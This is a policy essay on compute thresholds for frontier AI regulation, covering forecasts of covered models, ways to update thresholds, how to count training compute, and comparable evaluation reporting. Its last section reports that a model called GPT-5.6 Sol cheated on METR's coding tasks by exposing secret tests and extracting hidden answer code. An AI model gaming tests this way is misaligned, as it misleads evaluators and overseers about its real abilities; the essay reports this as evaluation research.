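Kotowski and colleagues also find that standards do relatively well when adjustment is easy and compliance costs are uncertain. Adjustment is hard for compute, because of the missing logs. It is often easier for evaluations, since a developer that still has the model can run another test. This favors standards more for evaluations than for compute, as does Kaplow's condition about similar cases.

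### Drafters who know the names

Notice and cost are reasons for having any rules, including those that favour the drafters' friends. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, examines rules that make lawmakers more impartial by keeping them uncertain about who will gain. He calls them veil rules, after John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Real legislators know who they are, so a veil rule must hide whose interests a decision will serve. For example, a market regulator who puts her savings in a blind trust can't tailor her decisions to benefit her own shares. Senator Sherman made a similar point in 1886 about a bill on counting presidential votes, telling colleagues that they were considering it at a time when neither party could gain from it.

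Vermeule argues that constitutions create this uncertainty by making lawmakers legislate for future conduct, in general terms, for a long period, or with a delay before the law takes effect. For instance, a pay raise that Congress votes itself can't take effect until after an election, when some of the members who voted for it may have lost their seats. He counts partiality toward political allies as self-interest, so the argument would extend to a legislator who wants to spare a company in her district.

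A law that applies only to future conduct can still target a known person. Vermeule imagines a statute that sets the death penalty for any future theft by a person named Vermeule, in a country that has only one. Everyone who votes for it knows whom it threatens. AI thresholds are closer to this than their general wording suggests. When the sponsors of the June 2026 draft used a $500 million revenue test, Hendrix could list the five companies she expected it to capture, and the sponsors could surely have done the same. The class of covered companies is at least open, since companies can grow into it or shrink out of it. Some lawyers treat a closed class, whose membership can never change, as the mark of a law that unconstitutionally targets individuals.

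The compute thresholds differ in how much their drafters could foresee. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered models that already existed, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The American threshold of 10^26 was roughly five times the estimated compute of GPT-4 and above that of every known model. The American drafters were therefore closer to a veil of ignorance, but not very close, because they could guess without a forecast that OpenAI and Google would be among the first to cross the threshold.

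A threshold can be fair even if legislators know which companies it will cover, but that knowledge removes one reason to trust it without examining it. The legislature should therefore give a reason for the number that doesn't depend on which companies are above it. Other parts of a reporting rule are easier to write without knowing who will benefit. A legislator can probably tell who gains if the revenue line moves from $500 million to $1 billion, but not who will gain in three years from a particular way of counting synthetic data. Vermeule warns that later interpreters, who do know whose interests are at stake, can exploit any ambiguity in the original text, and leaving the counting method open would create such an ambiguity.

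Lawmakers could set thresholds several years ahead, before some of the affected companies exist, so that it is harder to know whom the rules will help or hurt. That ignorance would make lawmakers more impartial, but also more likely to choose a useless number. Vermeule stresses that lawmakers who can't tell whom a decision will help also have less motive to act at all. He considers this tolerable for a Congress that the American founders thought too active, but it is harder to accept when Congress hasn't yet passed a frontier AI law.

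### How many models a fixed number will catch

The main drawback of fixing a threshold is that it becomes outdated. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that respond early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave society exposed. Kumar and Manning (2025) try to quantify how compute thresholds become outdated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which forecasts how many released models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028.

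They first estimate the total compute that the world will use for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their central case. This rate is a weighted average of the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023 and a 3.4-fold forecast by Romeo Dean, which they weight three times as heavily. They then assume that training released models takes 40% of the total in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers and running experiments.

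Kumar and Manning next divide the training budget among models of different sizes. In 2023, the models in their data used 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP altogether. The largest, Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25, and about 90% of the total went to models that used at least a tenth as much as Gemini Ultra. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues. They let the largest model's share of the budget vary, mostly between 5% and 50%, and give more weight to smaller shares because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale. Their program then draws models of suitable sizes until it has spent the budget. They run it a thousand times and report the median and the range that contains the middle 90% of results.

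| Forecast median (90% interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

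The upper rows add up every model released so far, while the last row counts only one year's releases, which partly explains why the last row looks so much more stable. Subtracting each median from the next gives a rough count of new models per year. About 22 new models pass 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028, while the number passing 10^26 grows from 7 to 34. An office that has to read a report on each new model would see its work double under the European threshold and grow nearly fivefold under the American one. These are serious increases, but much less dramatic than the difference between 165 and 15.

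The stability also comes largely from the assumptions. Suppose that 90% of the training budget always goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, and that the average model in this group takes 6% of the budget. The group will then contain fifteen models whether the budget is 10^26 FLOP or 10^28. Growth in total compute cancels out, and the count depends on how concentrated the industry is. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. A regulator should plan for that sort of variation rather than for fifteen models every year.

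Kumar and Manning could compare their results with counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models. Their median of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 was close to Epoch's 24. By mid-April 2025 Epoch counted 30, six of them from the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by December, above the forecast median of 45 but within the forecast interval. Two models were above 10^26 in April, compared with a forecast of seven by the end of the year. The predictions for the end of 2026, 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26, can be checked in the same way this month. These checks rely on outside estimates because many developers don't publish their training compute.

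In a test on older data, the forecast's 90% intervals also contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. The model's settings came from data for 2017 to 2023, so the test shows that the method can reproduce years it was fitted to, but is weaker evidence that it can predict later ones.

Epoch's list of notable models leaves out many small or obscure ones, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. On the other hand, the count includes models that companies offer only in China, and may include image and video generators that the EU's rules don't cover. It leaves out modified models, whose makers might have to report too. It also counts models instead of companies, so it doesn't show how many companies a regulator would have to oversee. The 34 new models above 10^26 forecast for 2028 could come from ten companies or from thirty.

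### The same skill for less arithmetic

Growing budgets push more models over a fixed threshold, but better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 4 × 10^24 in three years (10^26 ÷ 27). A model with that capability would then be far below the American threshold. It would also be below the European threshold of 10^25, which it would have crossed after a little more than two years.

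Threefold a year is near the middle of the published estimates. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found slower progress for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, with compute halving every sixteen months, or a gain of about 1.7-fold per year.

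The range makes a large difference over three years. At 1.8 times a year, the capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP would still need 1.7 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold. At 5.3 times, it would need only about 7 × 10^23. The language-model estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and measures how well models predict text, so it may not describe the present pace or apply equally to a skill such as finding software vulnerabilities.

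Developers can also improve a finished model with better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that current methods can improve performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The article suggests setting the threshold below the level of real concern as a safety buffer.

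Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer near the frontier and misses more models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse, so no adjustment to a single number can fix both.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing thresholds that match the purpose of the policy, so the legislature has to decide what its threshold is for. If the purpose is to learn what the most advanced developers are doing, the threshold should rise with their budgets. If it is to find every model with a given dangerous skill, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, and the regulator will need many more staff. The FRONTIER Act allows the threshold to be raised but not lowered, which is the opposite of what the second purpose requires.

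### Ways to keep the number current

Nearly everyone accepts that the thresholds need some way to change. Bommasani and colleagues received more than sixty responses to their draft report, and many of those that discussed thresholds said that they must adapt. The available methods differ in how much a developer can know beforehand, for example when it decides in January to train a model for release in October.

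| Method | What changes the threshold | What the company knows in January |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold relative to the largest run | A larger run by any developer | Today's line, if someone publishes it; a rival may raise it by October |
| Scheduled formula | The date | The exact number for October |
| Delegated power, as in the EU | A decision by the Commission | Today's number, and usually a few months' warning of a change |
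| Recommendations to the legislature, as in California | A new statute | Today's number, and the department's advice on the next one |
| Sunset clause | Expiry, unless the legislature renews the rule | The exact number until the expiry date, and nothing certain after it |

**A relative threshold** depends on the size of the largest run so far. In the version Kumar and Manning describe, a regulator looks at the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained in that period has to meet the extra requirements if it is at least a tenth the size of that model.

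Apart from corrections, the record for the largest run can only go up. A planned model that is too small to require reporting in January will therefore still be too small in October, but one that is large enough in January may no longer be by then. Our company can prepare to report so that the requirement doesn't surprise it, though the work may turn out to be unnecessary.

A company does need to know the size of the largest run to tell whether the threshold covers it, and that figure usually belongs to a competitor that would prefer to keep it private. The regulator would have to collect the figure and publish the threshold. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run and the regulator announced 8 × 10^25 FLOP, anyone could work out that the leader had used 8 × 10^26. Rounding would hide the exact figure but not the rough size. An error in the leader's count would also shift the threshold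 for every other company, and the leader might be a Chinese company that owes the regulator no report.

A relative threshold is also more open to strategic behaviour. A company that trains one model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP exempts all its own and its rivals' models below 3 × 10^26. The threshold also ignores absolute danger. Suppose the largest run starts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold each year. After three years, the threshold would have risen from 5 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^27, while a skill that once needed 10^26 would need only about 4 × 10^24 if efficiency tripled each year. The compute needed for that skill would have fallen from twice the threshold to less than one eight-hundredth of it. Kumar and Manning recognise the issue and say the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its distance from the frontier.

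**A scheduled formula** gives companies the most certainty. A statute could set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for 2026 and divide it by three every January. Lawmakers would also know less about which companies the later thresholds would cover, and Vermeule would count that in the formula's favour. But any error in the formula's rate compounds every year. After three years, the threshold would be about four and a half times too low if efficiency grew by only 1.8 times a year, and more than five times too high if it grew by 5.3 times a year.

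A formula could follow measured progress instead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses thresholds in "effective compute", which adjust for better methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law might refer to 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. But there is no agreed method for calculating this, and the result depends on which performance measure the regulator chooses. Companies would have to wait for each year's index, and a large company might gain from arguing about it. The index would also not reflect changes in danger, such as when a new defence makes an old capability less harmful.

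**Delegated power** works better for such changes because officials can consider anything relevant. The AI Act requires the European Commission to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold when technological developments make it necessary. The Commission can also add other benchmarks and indicators, which meets the request by Bommasani and colleagues that governments be able to replace a metric as well as update its value. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold. Under Article 97 of the Act, the European Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object before a change takes effect, and can extend this by another three. This period gives companies useful warning, but our company might finish training before it ends.

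American lawmakers have tried similar arrangements. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, and SB 1047 would have let a new state office change its compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that Congress could let an agency put a new threshold into effect before taking comments. This is the quickest method, but it is the worst for planning. Congress would also have to grant the power clearly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

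An agency that can update the threshold might not do so. A survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, cited in the same article, found that federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when the law set a definite interval. All the agencies surveyed said periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least some of the time. A duty to review the threshold every year or two therefore seems better than a power to act "when necessary", and it lets companies plan for the review date.

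**Annual recommendations** let elected lawmakers decide whether to change a law's definitions. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general redefine the covered models and developers by regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the enacted law, the state's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, which only the legislature can adopt. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and new ones are due every year after that.

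Companies lose little certainty this way, because they can follow a bill through the legislature. But the process is slow, because new Californian statutes ordinarily take effect the following January. The first recommendations would probably not change the threshold before 2028, even if the legislature agreed at once, and efficiency could triple in that time. Companies could also lobby on each proposal, knowing exactly how it would affect them.

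**A sunset clause** makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Those who want to keep an outdated number must then persuade the legislature to renew it, and everybody can plan until the date arrives. It works badly if the legislature is too divided to renew anything, because a useful duty to report then disappears along with the bad threshold, and regulators lose their series of comparable figures. Drafters could avoid this by letting only the number expire and naming a fallback, such as a figure that the regulator sets.

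The most sensible reporting rule would probably put a number in the statute, let a regulator raise or lower it, and fix a date for each review. The regulator could consider the size of the largest run in its review without making it the legal test, so companies would not need their rivals' figures. Any new number should apply only to training runs that start some months after the announcement. If a regulator lowered the threshold in March for runs starting from September, our company would keep the rule under which it had planned its October release. The lower threshold would not cover models already in training, perhaps including the one that prompted the change. The regulator could ask their developers for a short notice with whatever compute records they had kept, and require a full report only for the next model.

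## Counting training compute in the same way at every firm

A compute threshold treats developers alike only if they all count compute in the same way. Developers usually calculate training compute instead of measuring it directly. They can use the size of the model and its training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran. Both methods leave room for judgement, and laws differ on which parts of a model's development to include in the total.

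Suppose a developer called Cedar trains a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, or weights, on 3.5 × 10^13 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one.

### Counting from the model

For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. This forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic. Together they take about six operations per parameter per token:

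training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For Cedar's model, 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

A token counts every time the model trains on it. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, gives the example of a model that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens. The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute. The annex also describes a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and one with 3.8 billion that took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller model used more compute because it trained on eleven times as many tokens.

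The formula assumes a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, so its developer should enter only the active parameters, those that process a given token. If a model has 10^12 parameters but only 10^11 are active, a regulator who used the total would overestimate its compute tenfold.

The formula also leaves out some of the compute used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the missing term as 3 × layers × width × sequence length × training tokens, where width is the size of the attention step's output. The paper notes that this term is usually small, because developers use short sequences for most of training. If Cedar's model has 120 layers of width 16,000, the term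 adds about 2% with sequences of 8,000 tokens, but about 31% with sequences of 128,000.

The Commission tries to deal with this in a footnote, which allows the short formula if a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the tokens in its context. Any current model would pass, since a twelfth of even a million tokens is only about 83,000. The Commission probably meant to compare the context with the model's width. On that test, Cedar's width of 16,000 is not far above a twelfth of 128,000 tokens, so Cedar would have to add the attention term for its long sequences.

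### Counting from the chips

The other method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose Cedar used 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 82 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the usual precision, and Cedar's engineers put utilisation at 40%. The result is again 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

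The first three numbers are on an invoice or a specification sheet, but utilisation is harder to establish. The Commission assumes 50% in both of its worked examples. For Cedar, a utilisation of 35% would give 7.4 × 10^25 operations, and 45% would give 9.5 × 10^25. A developer could measure the operations instead, because H100 chips already contain counters that track them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and someone with access to the chip's firmware can reach them, so they would be more useful to a developer trying to report accurately than to a regulator checking a report it doubts.

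The two methods can also give different totals because they count different things. To save memory, some developers discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the chips' work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, so a count from the chips is a third higher than one from the model. The Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would include it, because they think such exclusions let developers hide parts of their work. The Commission's rule is better, because recomputation doesn't improve the model and counting it would give a developer with less memory a higher total for an identical model.

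### What the Commission asks providers to count

The Commission accepts either method but uses two definitions of training compute, so a company could have two correct totals for the same model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it uses cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

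The estimate must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30%, and the provider must document its method and assumptions. That margin is reasonable for a forecast before training but wide for a legal test. Two companies that each used exactly 10^25 FLOP could report 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, and both would be within the margin.

The annex doesn't specify which figure applies when a provider's margin of error spans the threshold. The Commission could require notice whenever the upper end of the margin reaches 10^25. A provider with a 30% margin would then have to notify once its estimate reached 7.7 × 10^24. One that could show its error was at most 5% would not have to notify until 9.5 × 10^24, which would give providers a reason to keep good records.

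### Seven disputed items

The table compares the Commission's cumulative count with the definition in California's SB 53, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, and with the principles Casper and colleagues propose.

| Item | EU guidance | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | Excludes them if only people learned from them | No rule | Count discarded branches; basic research is a grey area |
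| Reinforcement learning | Includes it, but not the training of reward models | Includes it | Count it, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Synthetic data | Includes its generation unless the data are public | No rule | Count its generation |
| Distillation | Excludes the teacher's training | No rule | Count the teacher's training, unless the teacher is free and open |
| Merged models | Includes the training of all the weights combined | No explicit rule | Count it, with the same exception for open models |
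| Work bought from others | No separate rule, but the general rule covers it | Unclear | Count it, using estimates where necessary |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts every operation equally | Counts integer and floating-point operations | No rule |

Large laboratories run the most experiments, so they gain most from leaving out failed runs. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches because a developer could otherwise omit large parts of a project. But it is hard to assign an experiment to a model. If a company learns something from a failed run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and then trains three models, it could add the full amount to each, a third to each, or all of it to the first. A model threshold should probably leave out failed runs if none of their weights or data end up in the final model. The compute used in failed runs is more useful in a report on how the company divides its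 total compute.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training favours whatever scored well. Leaving this compute out of the count would help companies that build reasoning models, especially those that do so by further training an older model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that Executive Order 14110 didn't specify whether any fine-tuning counted. This omission mattered less when fine-tuning used little compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute budget went to training after pre-training.

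When developers count the compute used for reinforcement learning, they should include the model's attempts at a task as well as the updates that follow. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would have missed over 99% of the compute. SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning but not the attempts, though a court would probably include them.

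Casper and colleagues would exempt training whose only purpose is to reduce risks, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a threshold doesn't discourage it. They admit that the line between safety and capability is hard to draw, and they would require an auditable justification for the exemption. If all supervised fine-tuning can come to 1% of the total, the exemption would reduce a developer's counted compute very little and could cause many disputes. The Commission does exclude evaluations and red-teaming, which are easier to separate because they don't change the model.

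Excluding the compute used to generate synthetic data would favor companies that already have a strong model to generate it. The Commission requires a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten to count the compute for all 100. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its own synthetic data shortly before training on it. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released in, for example, the six months before the project began. Erben and colleagues would count only data that depend on the current state of the model. They would exclude data that other developers could reuse, just as nobody counts the work of making a standard dataset.

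Distillation trains a student model to imitate a larger teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an early language model, for 3% of the compute. Leaving the teacher's compute out of the count helps a large laboratory that distils its own best model into cheaper ones. It also helps companies that distil a rival's model because they can't afford to train such a teacher. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

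Casper and colleagues think the most important loophole is leaving out the compute used to train a "teacher" model, whose outputs are used to train a "student". They note that DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of its stronger R1 model, but the well-known $6 million budget for V3 leaves out R1's training. The Commission's draft guidelines counted the teacher's compute, but the final version doesn't. Counting it would better indicate what the student might be able to do. But a company that used a rival's model seldom knows how much compute went into it, and every small model distilled from a frontier model would legally count as a frontier model, even if it runs on a phone. A better rule would leave the teacher's compute out of the total but require the developer to name the teacher and report its compute, if known, on a separate line.

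Developers also merge models by averaging or otherwise combining their weights. Leaving out the compute used to train the merged weights would favour laboratories that train several branches in parallel, a standard practice at some of them. Counting all of it can overstate the merged model's capabilities, since Erben and colleagues note that capabilities don't rise in proportion when two separately trained models are combined. Someone could merge two open-weight models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each using almost no additional compute, and the result would count as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. The annex doesn't explain how this fits with the Commission's test for modified models, which depends on whether the modification used a third of the original compute. If the merged branches share a pre-training run, it seems reasonable to count that run once.

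A company could buy synthetic data or pay a contractor to do part of the training. SB 53 counts changes that "the developer applies", which a lawyer could read as leaving out a contractor's work. Casper and colleagues would count purchases and treat formal partners as a single developer, so that companies couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting a project. When the seller won't reveal the compute, the buyer can estimate it from the price. A $4 million invoice would buy at most 2 million chip-hours at $2 an hour, or about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP at a typical speed. This estimate works less well for human-written data, which is expensive but takes no compute. Casper and colleagues therefore want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger a duty. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both, so a developer could have avoided the duties by staying below one.

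Chips work faster on numbers stored with fewer digits. A rule that gave less weight to low-precision operations would favour companies with the newest chips, which handle such formats best. Counting all operations equally avoids this and matches the six-operations formula, which ignores precision. The developer still has to use the chip's peak speed for the precision it trained in, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Entering the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run would roughly halve the count. California's SB 53 also includes integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. SB 53's wording is safer, since a company could otherwise argue that training with integers doesn't count.

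### One model, three totals

Cedar's pre-training took 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose Cedar then used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and that an earlier model had used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to write synthetic data that Cedar never published.

| What the definition includes | Addition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning as well | 1.2 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^25 |
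| Synthetic data as well | 8 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^26 |

A rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations would cover Cedar only under the last definition. Executive Order 14110 would have let Cedar argue for the first total. SB 53 requires the second total. Cedar could plausibly stop counting there, although California could reply that making the data was part of the original training run. If California used the Commission's definition, Cedar would be a frontier developer.

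Whether a firm counts discarded samples can also decide whether it crosses the threshold. Suppose the earlier model had 4 × 10^11 parameters too. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 8 × 10^11 operations, so 8 × 10^24 FLOP would produce 10 trillion tokens. If Cedar kept one trillion of them for training and counted only those, it would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 9.7 × 10^25. Counting the discarded samples as well, as the Commission instructs, would put the total back above the threshold.

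Reinforcement learning and synthetic data raise Cedar's count by 24%, so including them moves a model over the 10^26 FLOP threshold only if its pre-training took between about 8.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A company growing that fast would pass through this range in less than two months. For a leading laboratory, the definition therefore mostly affects when the rule first applies. For a smaller company that keeps training models of about the same size, the definition could determine whether they stay above or below the threshold for years.

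### How far apart two honest counts can be

Erben and colleagues used data from Epoch AI to compare training compute estimates based on the model with estimates based on the chips, for 23 models. The two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so some pairs were much further apart. These are outside estimates, based mostly on what developers have published. A developer with its own logs should do better, but there is little direct evidence of how accurate self-reports are, because nobody seems to have published a comparison between a company's reported total and its logs.

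Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate both figures and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If Cedar's two estimates were 8.4 × 10^25 and 1.18 × 10^26, the geometric mean would be about 9.95 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. When the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 20% of each, but not necessarily within 20% of the true figure. If Cedar left its synthetic data out of both estimates, the mean would omit it too.

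A large gap between the two estimates is more useful as a warning. Counts from the chips usually include everything, while counts from the model include only what the developer remembered to add. A regulator could ask for the number and type of chips, the length of the run, the expected utilisation and the basic size of the model, all of which Erben and colleagues would put in the notification. It could then repeat both calculations. If the count from the chips was far higher, the developer would have to explain where the rest of the compute went. This check takes little work, although a company that hid chips would pass it. For rented chips, a regulator could compare the figures with the cloud provider's billing records, but if a company splits a job between providers, each sees only its own part.

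To save work, Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They reason that 20% is within the measurement error and that thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart. But Cedar's reinforcement learning and synthetic data together make up 19% of its total, so Cedar could leave out both and report 8.4 × 10^25. It would be better to require developers that don't itemise these activities to add 25% to their pre-training compute. Cedar would then report 1.05 × 10^26, close to its full count, without tracking each activity.

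### Compute used after training

None of these definitions includes inference compute, which a model uses when it answers customers. *Beyond Training* compares the AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference compute. This omission matters more as reasoning models like o1 spread. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write that inference often uses much more compute than training over the life of a leading model. They cite Google's report that inference accounted for 60% of the company's machine learning energy use from 2019 to 2021.

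Adding all this compute to the training total would be a mistake, because a popular model would cross the threshold through heavy use without becoming more capable. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as answering, so a model that has processed three times as many tokens for customers as it trained on has used as much compute in service as in training. Cedar's model would reach that point after about 105 trillion tokens.

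The amount of inference compute per task is more informative. Cedar's model uses about 8 × 10^15 FLOP to write ten thousand tokens on a problem. Writing ten million tokens takes a thousand times as much compute and may produce a much better answer. A developer can't include a single figure for this in its training total, because users and later software can change the amount. It makes more sense to report the amount with each evaluation result, as one of the test conditions.

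Many companies could train new models on their customers' conversations with an earlier model, and it is unclear whether they should count the compute used to generate that model's replies. Read literally, the Commission's rule on synthetic data would require them to. However, the AI Act's recital on cumulative compute refers only to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities" of a model before deployment, and answering a customer has a different purpose. The Commission should state which reading it prefers, since the amount of compute could be very large for a company with many users.

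### What a small firm would need

A small firm can make a basic count in a few minutes, because it knows how many parameters its model has and how many tokens it trained on, and its cloud bill lists the chip-hours it bought. The extra items take longer, especially if nobody logged the discarded synthetic data. Casper and colleagues want an itemised report that describes each activity, shows the calculation, and justifies every estimate and exemption. That might take a firm with five activities a few days, but a large laboratory may have hundreds of activities. The work would still take a larger share of the small firm's staff time, and most small firms would do it only to show that they were far below the threshold.

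A safe harbour would avoid this by guaranteeing in law that anyone who follows a stated method in good faith has complied, even if a more precise count would have given a different answer. The method should therefore be simple and overestimate compute. A count based on the chips suits this because it automatically includes reinforcement learning, data generation and failed runs on the firm's own or rented chips.

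Suppose a firm used 3 million H100 chip-hours for everything connected with a model. At the 16-bit peak speed and the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation, that comes to 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the European threshold. The firm could file that calculation with its cloud bill and do nothing more. If it had used 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the formula would give 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, and the firm would have to do the itemised count. That count might still come out below the threshold, because the firm could leave out experiments and use its real utilisation.

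For this to work, the regulator would have to publish the peak speed of each common chip at each precision, along with the utilisation to assume. It would also need a way to include compute that doesn't appear on the firm's own bill. The firm could count bought data by converting the seller's price to chip-hours. For downloaded weights, it could use the original developer's published total, and the regulator could list defaults for models whose developers never published one. Without those defaults, a firm that started from one of these models might be unable to use the formula.

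The promise should cover honest mistakes but not hidden chips, and the regulator should be able to correct the constants only for future training runs. Firms of any size should be allowed to use the formula. Large developers would seldom benefit, because the formula would put most of their models over the threshold, so the same rule could apply to every firm without an exemption for small ones.

California could write such a formula into its definition. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that they are covered, how complex the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A formula based on planned chip-hours would do well on all three. The department could also recommend adding a sentence on synthetic data to settle whether Cedar has to report.

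## Reporting evaluation results that can be compared across firms

Honest scores for the same model on the same test can differ widely, while honest counts of its training compute are usually fairly close. A score depends on what the testers let the model do, how many attempts they gave it and what they counted as success. In 2026 METR published three results for one OpenAI model, and ARC Prize published two for another. In both cases the results differed because of a choice about the test, with no change to the model.

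### How to score a model that cheats

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. In its intermediate submissions, Sol sometimes hid code that exposed a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

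| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each treatment of cheating has some merit. Counting it as failure measures the work that the model does within the rules, which is what a customer wants to know. Counting it as success gives the model credit for getting past obstacles, which may interest a security official more, although stealing the answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could have done the task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, even though this treatment sounds neutral. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

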